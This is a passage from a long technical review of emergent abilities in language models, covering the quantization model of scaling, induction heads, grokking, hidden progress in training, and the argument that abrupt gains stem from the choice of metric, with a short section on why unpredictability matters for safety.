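They find the evidence on language models suggestive but incomplete. One of their better candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. Scale played no part in that result, and another team concluded that the representation was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb than to a compact model. Another candidate is a language model whose loss fell sharply as it acquired an internal representation of syntax.

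Baherwani and colleagues have since supplied the kind of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. They took the attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token, from a checkpoint that could do a task. They imposed those patterns on the previous checkpoint, which could not. Doing this for 16 of the network's attention heads, the components that produce these patterns, recovered most of the missing performance. This ties the new ability to an identifiable internal change, but it does not show that a description of those heads could replace the description of the whole network.

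Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues by contrast that these abilities are genuinely emergent. A network's ability to recognise cats, for instance, is spread across its weights and belongs to no single neuron. Rogers and Luccioni accept a similar notion of emergence for language models, but point out that it applies equally to a simple network that sorts film reviews into good and bad. This criterion also cannot explain why some abilities improve abruptly and others do not.

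Other definitions try to make emergence testable. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) requires the model to learn a specific structure that produces sudden improvements on several tasks at once, so a jump on one narrow test would not qualify. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines emergence relative to the observer's computing power. When a simple rule generates complicated patterns, an observer with enough computing power can run the rule forward, while one with less has to learn the patterns themselves. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) sides with Krakauer and colleagues. It describes an abrupt curve as neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, and notes that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested against the stricter standard.

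### The claim that matters for safety

Of the three, unpredictability matters most, because a developer who knows that the next model will gain a dangerous ability can prepare safeguards, restrict access or decide against training it, however steeply performance rises with scale. Without that knowledge, even a smooth improvement can catch the developer out. The relevant evidence is what the developer has before deciding to train or release the model, so an explanation found afterwards comes too late. CSET notes that the smooth metrics in Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's paper came after other researchers had already found the jumps.

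When forecasting fails, abruptness determines how much warning ordinary testing gives. Developers have time to react if successive models score 20, 40 and 60 per cent, but not if the score jumps from 1 to 80. CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws. Researchers now use AI models to find such flaws, so only the suddenness is still hypothetical. The amount of warning also depends on how far apart developers space their models, since a gradual rise can happen entirely within an eightfold increase in size.

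Whether the change is one of kind has little direct effect on the danger. An attack does the same damage whether the model behind it has reorganised internally or has only become slightly more reliable at each step. But research into internal changes can help with forecasting, as Howe's early signal did. So far that method works on small models, and only for abilities that researchers have already named and whose internal precursors they know.

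## How abrupt learning of parts adds up to a smooth average

As the addition example showed, a model can learn a rare skill with almost no effect on its average loss. Even if the answers to sums made up one token in 100,000, ten times the share assumed there, raising their probability from 0.01 to 1 would lower the loss by only 0.000046 nats. On a graph 1,000 pixels tall that runs from 2 to 4 nats, that drop would be about a fortieth of a pixel. By Hoffmann's formula, making Chinchilla and its training text each 0.06 per cent larger would have lowered its loss by the same amount.

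If a model learned 2,000 skills of this size at different moments, its loss would fall by 0.092 nats, and no single step would be visible. The curve would look the same if all 2,000 skills had improved gradually, so a smooth curve is no evidence of how suddenly a model learns any one of them. Averaging alone doesn't explain why the curve follows a power law. That explanation also requires an assumption about how common different skills are.

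### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, supplied such an assumption. They propose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, after the packets of energy in physics. A model either has a given skill or lacks it. Training adds skills in order of usefulness, and larger training runs get further down the list. The share of tokens that depend on a skill falls as a power law of its position on that list:

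p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

Here k is the skill's rank, α (alpha) sets how quickly the shares fall, and Z is the constant that makes them add up to 1. Suppose that every token depends on exactly one skill, and that a model's loss on a token is a if it has the skill and b if it lacks it. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The square brackets contain the share of tokens whose skill the model still lacks. Replacing this sum with an integral gives

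L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (αZ)

The loss above the floor a is therefore a power law in the number of skills, even though each skill arrives in a single step. For a small worked example, let α = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, which makes Z about 1.645:

| Skills learned | Tokens whose skill is missing | Average loss | Drop from the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.116 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 1.059 | 0.0028 |
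| 40 | 1.5% | 1.030 | 0.0007 |
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.015 | 0.0002 |

With an exponent of about 1, each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the excess loss, and the individual steps soon become too small to notice. Real models have much lower exponents. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for the Pythia models, so doubling the number of skills cuts the excess loss by only 5.6 per cent, and halving it takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

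If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its parameter count N, so excess loss falls as N^−α. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills require more text, and excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the amount of training data.

This implies that the exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. Hoffmann's published values are in that order, at 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data (the model would give 0.25 for data), but Kaplan's are in the opposite order, at 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data.

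The model could also explain why some test scores jump while others climb gradually. A score jumps if the task depends on a single skill, or on several that are about equally common in the training text. It rises gradually if the task depends on skills that differ widely in how common they are. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, though developers would first have to know which ability to look for.

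### A data set with the right structure

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a data set of 500 subtasks called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. One of the first 500 bits is switched on, and its position identifies the subtask. The other 100 bits are random, and the answer depends on only three of them, a different three for each subtask. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the three are on and 0 otherwise. The network has to discover from examples which bits matter. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with exponent 1.4, so the 100th most common subtask was about 630 times rarer than the most common one.

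The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then fell quickly. The average over all subtasks fell smoothly, approximately following a power law, whether the researchers varied training time, the number of examples or the width of the network. Networks generally learned common subtasks first. The results for width were noisier, possibly because a small network's random starting parameters influenced which subtasks it learned. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the researchers built the necessary structure into the data, so it can't show that language has that structure.

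*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) explains why learning is abrupt in such a network. In its simplified version of the network, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters, one in each layer. Training changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the other, so progress is very slow while both are small and then accelerates. Every skill follows an S-shaped learning curve, and a skill half as common takes twice as long to appear. After adjusting one constant to fit the most common skill, Nam and colleagues correctly predicted when a real two-layer network would learn the next four. They knew in advance what the skills were and how often each occurred, which nobody knows for a language model.

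### Evidence from language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven Pythia models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. More often it fell at several sizes, which they attribute to those tokens depending on many skills at once. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain a sharp curve by one skill and a gradual curve by many. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat the process as smooth. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

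They then tried to find the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they calculated how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and they grouped tokens with similar results. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. On a logarithmic plot of group size against rank, the slope was −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts from Pythia's loss curve. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and call the result roughly compatible with the theory, but a measurement this imprecise barely tests it. A slope of −1.24 implies an α of 0.24, at which halving the excess loss would take 18 times as many skills, while the predicted slope implies an α of 0.083, at which it would take 4,200 times as many.

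Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) provide better evidence for hidden steps in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and split each change in its loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved. They then grouped tokens whose loss had changed at the same time along the same direction. In one group, 97 per cent of the tokens required carrying a digit, although the method used no information about carrying. In groups based on the ordinary loss curves, that share never exceeded 51 per cent. The method also found sudden changes after the overall loss had levelled off. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, it identified grammatical constructions.

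The assumption that training adds skills in a fixed order has some support in larger models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models first reached 80 per cent accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and the order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The agreement was much weaker when the threshold was set relative to each model's own best score.

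The same study also casts doubt on the assumption that skills are independent of one another. Some of the tasks combined two others, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill appeared no earlier than either of its parts, which suggests that some skills build on others. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, which was close enough to establish the order but too far apart to measure how suddenly each skill appeared.

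A power law in loss is not enough to establish that models learn in discrete steps, because other theories derive scaling laws without assuming that skills are learned one at a time. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and concludes that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use no list of skills. They predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched the results of small models trained on two data sets.

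Researchers still use the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives from it a law in which the benefit of a bigger network depends on how much unique text is available, whereas in the original version parameters and data limit the number of skills separately. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why an architecture that can perform more kinds of computation should also have a better loss curve.

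### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked inside networks to see what changes when a skill appears. The best-known case is unusual because it is large enough to show up in the overall loss. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers during training and found a small bump in the loss curve of every model with more than one layer, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They point out that the effect of learning arithmetic would be tiny on the same curve.

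During the bump, the models developed induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. A head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token to the position after it, which marks "Dursley" as a token that follows "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, uses that mark to attend to "Dursley" and copy it. The models in Howe's forecasting experiment learned to copy in the same way.

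To measure the effect, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th, where the model has more context. The difference was less than 0.15 nats before the bump and about 0.4 afterwards. It stayed there for the rest of training and was similar across model sizes. Some individual predictions got worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, models became better at completing a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

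The researchers also tested whether induction heads caused the improvement, since timing alone does not prove it. They changed the architecture so that each position also carried information about the previous token, which lets one layer do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models then showed the improvement for the first time, and two-layer models showed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models that had only attention layers eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models and had only 15 checkpoints for them, so the evidence there is correlational.

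Later work narrowed this conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models on tasks demonstrated by ten examples in the prompt. Performance depended mostly on a different type of head, the function-vector head, which encodes the task. Removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as removing random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Induction heads did affect the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, so the two measures capture different abilities. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none had changed in the other direction. The bump in the loss therefore marks a real internal change, but learning from examples in a prompt depends mostly on heads that mature later.

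### Grokking and hidden progress

In other cases, the internal change is gradual and only the score changes suddenly. A network sometimes memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes accurate on those too. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add on a clock face with 113 positions, where 100 + 50 gives 37. The transformer was trained on 30 per cent of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the data to get the remaining pairs right too.

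Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network and found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It does this at five frequencies, and counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle a different number of times at each one. The five resulting waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Knowing this, they could measure how far the method had developed at earlier points in training. One measure keeps only the five frequencies in the network's output and calculates the loss on that basis. Another removes those frequencies and calculates the loss on the training examples, which shows how far the network still relies on memory. The two measures revealed three phases:

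- **Up to pass 1,400**, the network memorised the training examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400**, the rotation method took shape while the ordinary loss stayed flat on both old and new examples.
- **From 9,400 to 14,000**, the network shed its memorised answers, and accuracy on new examples shot up.

The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had built the mechanism behind it. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised answers. Without that or a similar penalty, these networks never grokked. With enough data, the delay between success on old and new examples disappeared. Large language models often see most of their text only once, so grokking does not directly explain their abrupt gains. It does show that a network can make steady progress while its score stays flat.

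Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found hidden progress without any memorising, because their networks saw fresh examples throughout training. The networks had to compute a parity like the ones in Michaud's data set. In one version, the answer depended on 3 of 50 bits, which could be chosen in 19,600 ways. Error stayed near 50 per cent for most of training and then fell to zero.

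The network does not appear to find the right combination by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials of one small version of the problem, no network succeeded near the start. Barak and colleagues explained why mathematically. In the cases they could analyse, the first training updates already differ slightly between the bits that matter and the bits that don't, and training gradually amplifies the difference. For an idealised network, they proved that error stays at 49 per cent or more for nearly all the time before the network succeeds.

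### Attention patterns and the timing of new skills

Baherwani and colleagues connected these ideas in ordinary language models. Their ten seeds for each size of Pythia help with the problem that Michaud and colleagues had with single runs. They counted a skill as present once the right token was the model's most probable next token, and they searched each run's checkpoints for the first one that qualified. Besides copying a sequence, they tested three other skills:

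- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, such as "attention" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- working out who receives something, for example that John must be giving it to Mary

In all four cases, the probability of the right token rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints. Probability is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create these jumps. However, most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a change that took a billion tokens would still look instantaneous.

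The jumps coincided with changes in what particular heads attended to. Before models could copy, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, some attended to the preceding token and others to the token the model should copy. In the John and Mary example, one head moved most of its attention from the wrong name to the right one.

Transplanting the attention patterns of 16 heads into the preceding checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance, which is evidence that changes in these patterns caused the improvement. No single head accounted for the whole jump. The transplant left all the checkpoint's parameters unchanged, so the rest of the earlier network could already produce most of the improvement when given the right attention patterns. The evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they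 then used to show the result.

Most of the analysis used a single prompt per skill, but when the team tried several copying prompts on the 410-million-parameter models, the jumps came at different times for different prompts. The sets of important heads overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with 5 per cent for randomly chosen heads. So even copying isn't quite the kind of indivisible unit used in the quantization model.

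As with copying, larger models acquired the other skills earlier on average and in more of the ten runs. In the original quantization model, size matters because a bigger network has room for more skills. These results suggest that size also matters because a bigger network finds the necessary patterns sooner. Whether and when a model learns a skill also depends partly on the random seed, which fits other findings that results across seeds can be bimodal. An average over thousands of skills would still be smooth, because skills learned early would largely offset those learned late.

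To find out what makes an attention pattern hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern. In one task, each output was the parity of a few input bits. With 8 input bits, the models could learn any pattern. With 32, they learned the pattern within 10,000 steps only if each output depended on one bit or on all of them. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Plateaus lasted longer on longer rows, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length.

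Earlier work on induction heads also found abrupt learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that loss in a controlled task drops suddenly to almost zero when the heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time before the heads form grows with the square of the context length.

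In the artificial tasks, giving a model more attention heads generally helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. Extra layers made the parity task harder, so not every way of enlarging a network speeds up learning. Baherwani and colleagues caution that they studied only elementary skills in language models below a billion parameters. It is unknown whether the same explanation covers a skill like writing a working program.

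### Choosing inner measures in advance

A measure that rises steadily before a skill appears would be a useful warning only if researchers could choose it before seeing the skill. Nanda and colleagues could not have done so, because their measures depend on five frequencies they read off the finished network. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, researchers still typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

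Barak and colleagues came closer with one of their measures, the largest change in any of the network's weights since the start of training. It grew during the plateau and distinguished a network that was learning from one trained on noise. They derived it from a theory of how training works on parity problems rather than by analyzing a finished network, so they had to know that the problem was a parity.

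Two of the newer methods require less knowledge of the skill, but both rely on information from after it has appeared. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method can find a skill without anyone naming it first, but it needs checkpoints from the whole training run. Liu and colleagues predicted the learning curves of combined tasks without testing those tasks during training. They compared a model's internal activity on the new task with its activity on tasks whose curves they knew, and explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. The comparison uses only prompts the model answers correctly, so it cannot be made for an ability the model does not yet have.

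Howe could forecast copying because earlier research had analyzed how induction heads work and shown what has to form before them. For most abilities, including the dangerous ones, nobody has yet identified a comparable precursor.

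## The argument that abrupt gains come from the choice of metric

Researchers studying induction heads and grokking look for a change inside the network when an ability appears. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argued that the choice of metric can explain many abrupt gains without such a change. If a metric gives no credit until the whole answer is right, a model can get steadily better at every token while its score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats the metric as the first thing to check in any claim of emergence.

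The BIG-bench organisers had already noticed that cross-entropy could improve smoothly on a task where accuracy jumped. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula and tested its predictions.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

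The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, the paper uses a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative.
2. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives the right token. So p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.
3. Exact match requires all L tokens of the answer to be right. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L.
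4. Token edit distance counts the wrong tokens instead. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p), so it improves in proportion to p.

The table shows the chance of a perfect answer at three lengths, and the expected number of wrong tokens at the longest.

| p | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% | 4 |
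| 0.9 | 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 0.2 |

If a model's per-token accuracy, p, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its errors in a 20-token answer fall from ten to four on average, but its exact-match score rises by only about one percentage point. The score climbs from 12 to 82 per cent as p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, although the model makes fewer than two fewer errors per answer on average.

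Scores are plotted against model size rather than p, which changes the curve somewhat. Suppose the loss on each answer token is 0.69 at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Then p is 0.50, 0.71, 0.84 and 0.92 at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters. The four models score 3, 18, 42 and 65 per cent on five-token answers, and 0.0001, 0.1, 3 and 18 per cent on 20-token answers. The curve for 20-token answers is the same as the curve for five-token answers, but shifted to the right by a factor of 100 in model size.

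If loss falls as a power law in model size, a longer answer delays the rise in the score but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. The rise looks more abrupt for long answers because more of the flat stretch before it falls within the range of models that people have built. Miranda said in a 2024 interview with AIhub that the formula gives a sharp rise even for a single token. The steepness depends on how fast the loss on the answer falls. In the example, a tenfold increase in model size can add at most 25 points to the score.

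Multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold, although it involves no multiplication because the model makes only one choice per question. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to near certainty within a short period. The average score on a whole test rises abruptly only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. If the questions differ widely in difficulty, the average rises gradually.

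### Success rates too small for the test

Schaeffer and colleagues also blame small tests for apparently abrupt gains. A test of 1,000 questions measures success in steps of 0.1 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 will score zero on it 99 times out of 100, the same score as a model that never succeeds. The test would need about 300,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one success. On 20-token answers, a rise in per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the success rate by more than 800, yet a 1,000-question test would still show zero nearly half the time. Some of the tests behind claims of emergence were far smaller. One of the six emergent BIG-bench tasks that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* examined in detail had only 32 questions.

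Counting wrong tokens gets more information from the same test, because 1,000 five-token answers provide 5,000 observations. A larger test also reveals more, even with the same metric. Having too few large models can also make gains look abrupt, because the steep part of the curve can fall between two neighbouring sizes.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the all-or-nothing score but took many more attempts. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer each question repeatedly until one or two attempts pass, up to a limit of about 100,000. The number of passes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would have recorded as zero. These rates improved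 steadily with model size.

If loss on the answer follows a power law, the success rate should be e^(−cN^(−α)), where α is now positive and c accounts for the length of the answer. Hu and colleagues fitted this curve to the tiny success rates of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of the largest. For one series, they forecast that 5.987 per cent of attempts at a set of programming exercises would pass, and 5.990 per cent did. Their three other forecasts missed the true rate by 2, 3 and 19 per cent of its value. The largest error was for naming a film from a row of emojis, a standard example of an abrupt gain.

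These forecasts used a separate curve for each question and, where a question was too hard for the small models, also used the loss on the correct answer. A single curve for the whole test missed by 9 to 21 per cent, because scores on easy questions reach their maximum when scores on hard ones have barely started to improve.

This is better evidence of predictability than a curve drawn afterwards, but the forecasts reached only 1.6 times beyond the largest model in the fit. The largest model passed no more than 6 per cent of attempts on any task, so the experiment didn't test a forecast of the steep part of the curve. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing is right a quarter of the time with four options, which hides small improvements.

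Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow an unusual pattern that the model has to pick up. Each task had only 20 questions. On five of the tasks, success rates accelerated faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models failed so consistently that the shape of the curve remained unclear.

Multi-step answers cannot explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the formula, the chance of getting all the steps right grows more slowly than the formula predicts as models get larger, because the hardest step increasingly determines the growth rate. They suggest instead that a second, better mechanism inside the network takes over. A curve based on this idea fitted the data well, but they acknowledge that this is weak evidence for it.

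GPT-3's three-digit addition scores show a similar bend. If the scores are treated as success probabilities and the loss falls steadily, their negative logarithm should shrink by the same factor with every doubling of model size. It shrank by 5 or 6 per cent per doubling from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, then by nearly half per doubling up to 175 billion. This calculation is rough, because scores below 1 per cent may reflect lucky guesses, and because a model that always writes its most probable answer introduces a separate threshold. Still, p^L and a steadily falling loss do not reproduce this jump, and the loss on the digits would also have had to start falling much faster.

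### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had the four publicly available GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero for the smaller models and then jumped for larger ones. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match.

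As answers got longer, exact match fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. Both results match the formula. These results are more informative than the smoothness across model sizes, which rests on only four widely spaced models.

Edit distance also measures only one kind of partial success. Quanta Magazine gave the example of 100 + 278, where 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. With one token per digit, 376 has one wrong token, but so does 978, which is off by 600. A smooth curve under this metric shows that models get more digits right, but not necessarily that their answers get closer to the correct number.

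For other model families, the researchers had to rely on published BIG-bench results. They searched for abrupt gains with a formula they call the emergence score, which is the breakthroughness measure under another name:

emergence score = s × (y_max − y_min) / √median[(y_i − y_(i−1))²]

Here y_i is the score of the i-th model in order of size, and y_max and y_min are the highest and lowest scores. s is +1 if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest score, and −1 if it is smaller.

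At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics had any results with a high emergence score. The measure can miss cases, as Berti and colleagues point out. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the threshold for a high score, despite the jump from 20 to 90. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also used the list Wei had compiled by hand. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities on that list.

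That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, which the paper does not report. If the share were 90 per cent, 92 per cent among the emergent tasks would be unsurprising. However, the paper notes that BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, which makes the absence of jumps under the other metrics stronger evidence for its argument.

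The researchers also warn that searching so many combinations of task, metric and model family will turn up some jumps by chance. They count at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the total at roughly a million combinations, although multiplying their figures gives 88,000, which is still enough for the warning to hold.

A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. The researchers picked tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored its outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. They could not repeat this with PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so many of the published jumps remained untested.

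*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already tried something similar and reached the opposite conclusion. On three tasks that require written answers, the jump remained under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for answers resembling the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this in an appendix, with simulations showing that BLEU and one version of ROUGE can change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it looks for matching sequences of four words. Partial credit is therefore not enough to make a metric smooth. But if critics of emergence dismiss every metric that shows a jump, no result could count against them. They need a criterion that doesn't depend on the result, such as whether the metric changes in proportion to p.

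In their last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create abrupt gains in image models, where they knew of no reports of any, by changing only the scoring. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. Average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the share rose abruptly as the networks grew.

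"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports abrupt gains in transformers that classified handwritten characters, when they got credit only if every character in a short sequence was right, and in a simpler network that read handwritten digits. Brando Miranda, a coauthor, compared this to an interventional experiment, in which researchers change one variable and observe the effect. The results prove that scoring alone can produce an abrupt curve, but not that it produced the abrupt curves seen in language models.

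### Dependent errors and uneven tokens

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true", and in an appendix that error rates vary across tokens. They keep both simplifications because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

The argument does not require errors on different tokens to be independent. The probability of a perfect answer always equals the product of each token's probability given that the earlier tokens are right, as in the calculation for 47 + 85. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) states the argument in this form. If q is the chance of completing each step after succeeding at all the earlier ones, the chance of completing r steps is q^r.

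Dependence between errors does matter when researchers estimate p by counting wrong tokens, because the same average error rate can produce very different exact-match scores. Suppose 1 per cent of the tokens in a set of 100-token answers are wrong. If the errors are independent, 37 per cent of the answers are perfect. If the errors cluster, with ten in each faulty answer, 90 per cent are perfect.

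Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors do cluster in long outputs. They estimate that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. In place of p^L, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest. If k grows more slowly than n, a long answer has fewer places to go wrong than its token count suggests, and p^L exaggerates the effect of length. Arbuzov and colleagues drew this model together from other people's results, and they note that nobody has yet measured all its quantities on a single benchmark.

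Average loss can also fail to track success on a task because some tokens matter more than others. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of long texts in which perplexity on the 9 per cent of key tokens correlated at −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the other 91 per cent had almost no correlation with it. The metric argument requires loss to fall smoothly on the tokens of the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues cite scaling laws as a reason to expect this, but those laws describe average loss over all text, which can hide a sudden drop on one rare skill. Only measuring loss on the task itself can settle whether it falls smoothly there.

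### Abruptness and predictability

The argument shows that a jump in exact match or multiple-choice accuracy is not, by itself, evidence of an equally sudden change in the model. Anyone who claims such a change has to check a continuous metric on the same task, with enough questions to detect rare successes. When Schaeffer and colleagues did this for the arithmetic problems and the LaMDA tasks, most of the apparent suddenness disappeared.

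Schaeffer and colleagues' argument does not establish that every ability develops gradually. In the caption of their summary figure, they write that researchers' metrics create emergent abilities. They are more careful in the limitations section, where they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities" appear to be mirages. They also allow that some abilities may appear abruptly for other reasons, such as a real bend in the scaling law. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found thresholds that remain under continuous metrics, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

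A jump caused by scoring can still matter in practice. Wei argues that in arithmetic only the right answer counts, and CSET notes that a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that can't do it at all. Miranda replies that schools give partial credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one. Both positions are reasonable, because someone who relies on the sums needs exact match, while someone studying how the ability develops needs partial credit. Hu and colleagues also object to changing the metric, because a smooth curve under another metric does not explain why the score people care about rises so suddenly.

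The argument shows less about predictability. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for", but his paper contains no forecast for an untested model. The formula converts one score into another for the same model. Forecasting a larger model's score also requires forecasting p, and exact match magnifies any error in that forecast. If the forecast for p is 0.95, give or take 0.02, the success rate on 20-token answers could be anywhere from 23 to 54 per cent.

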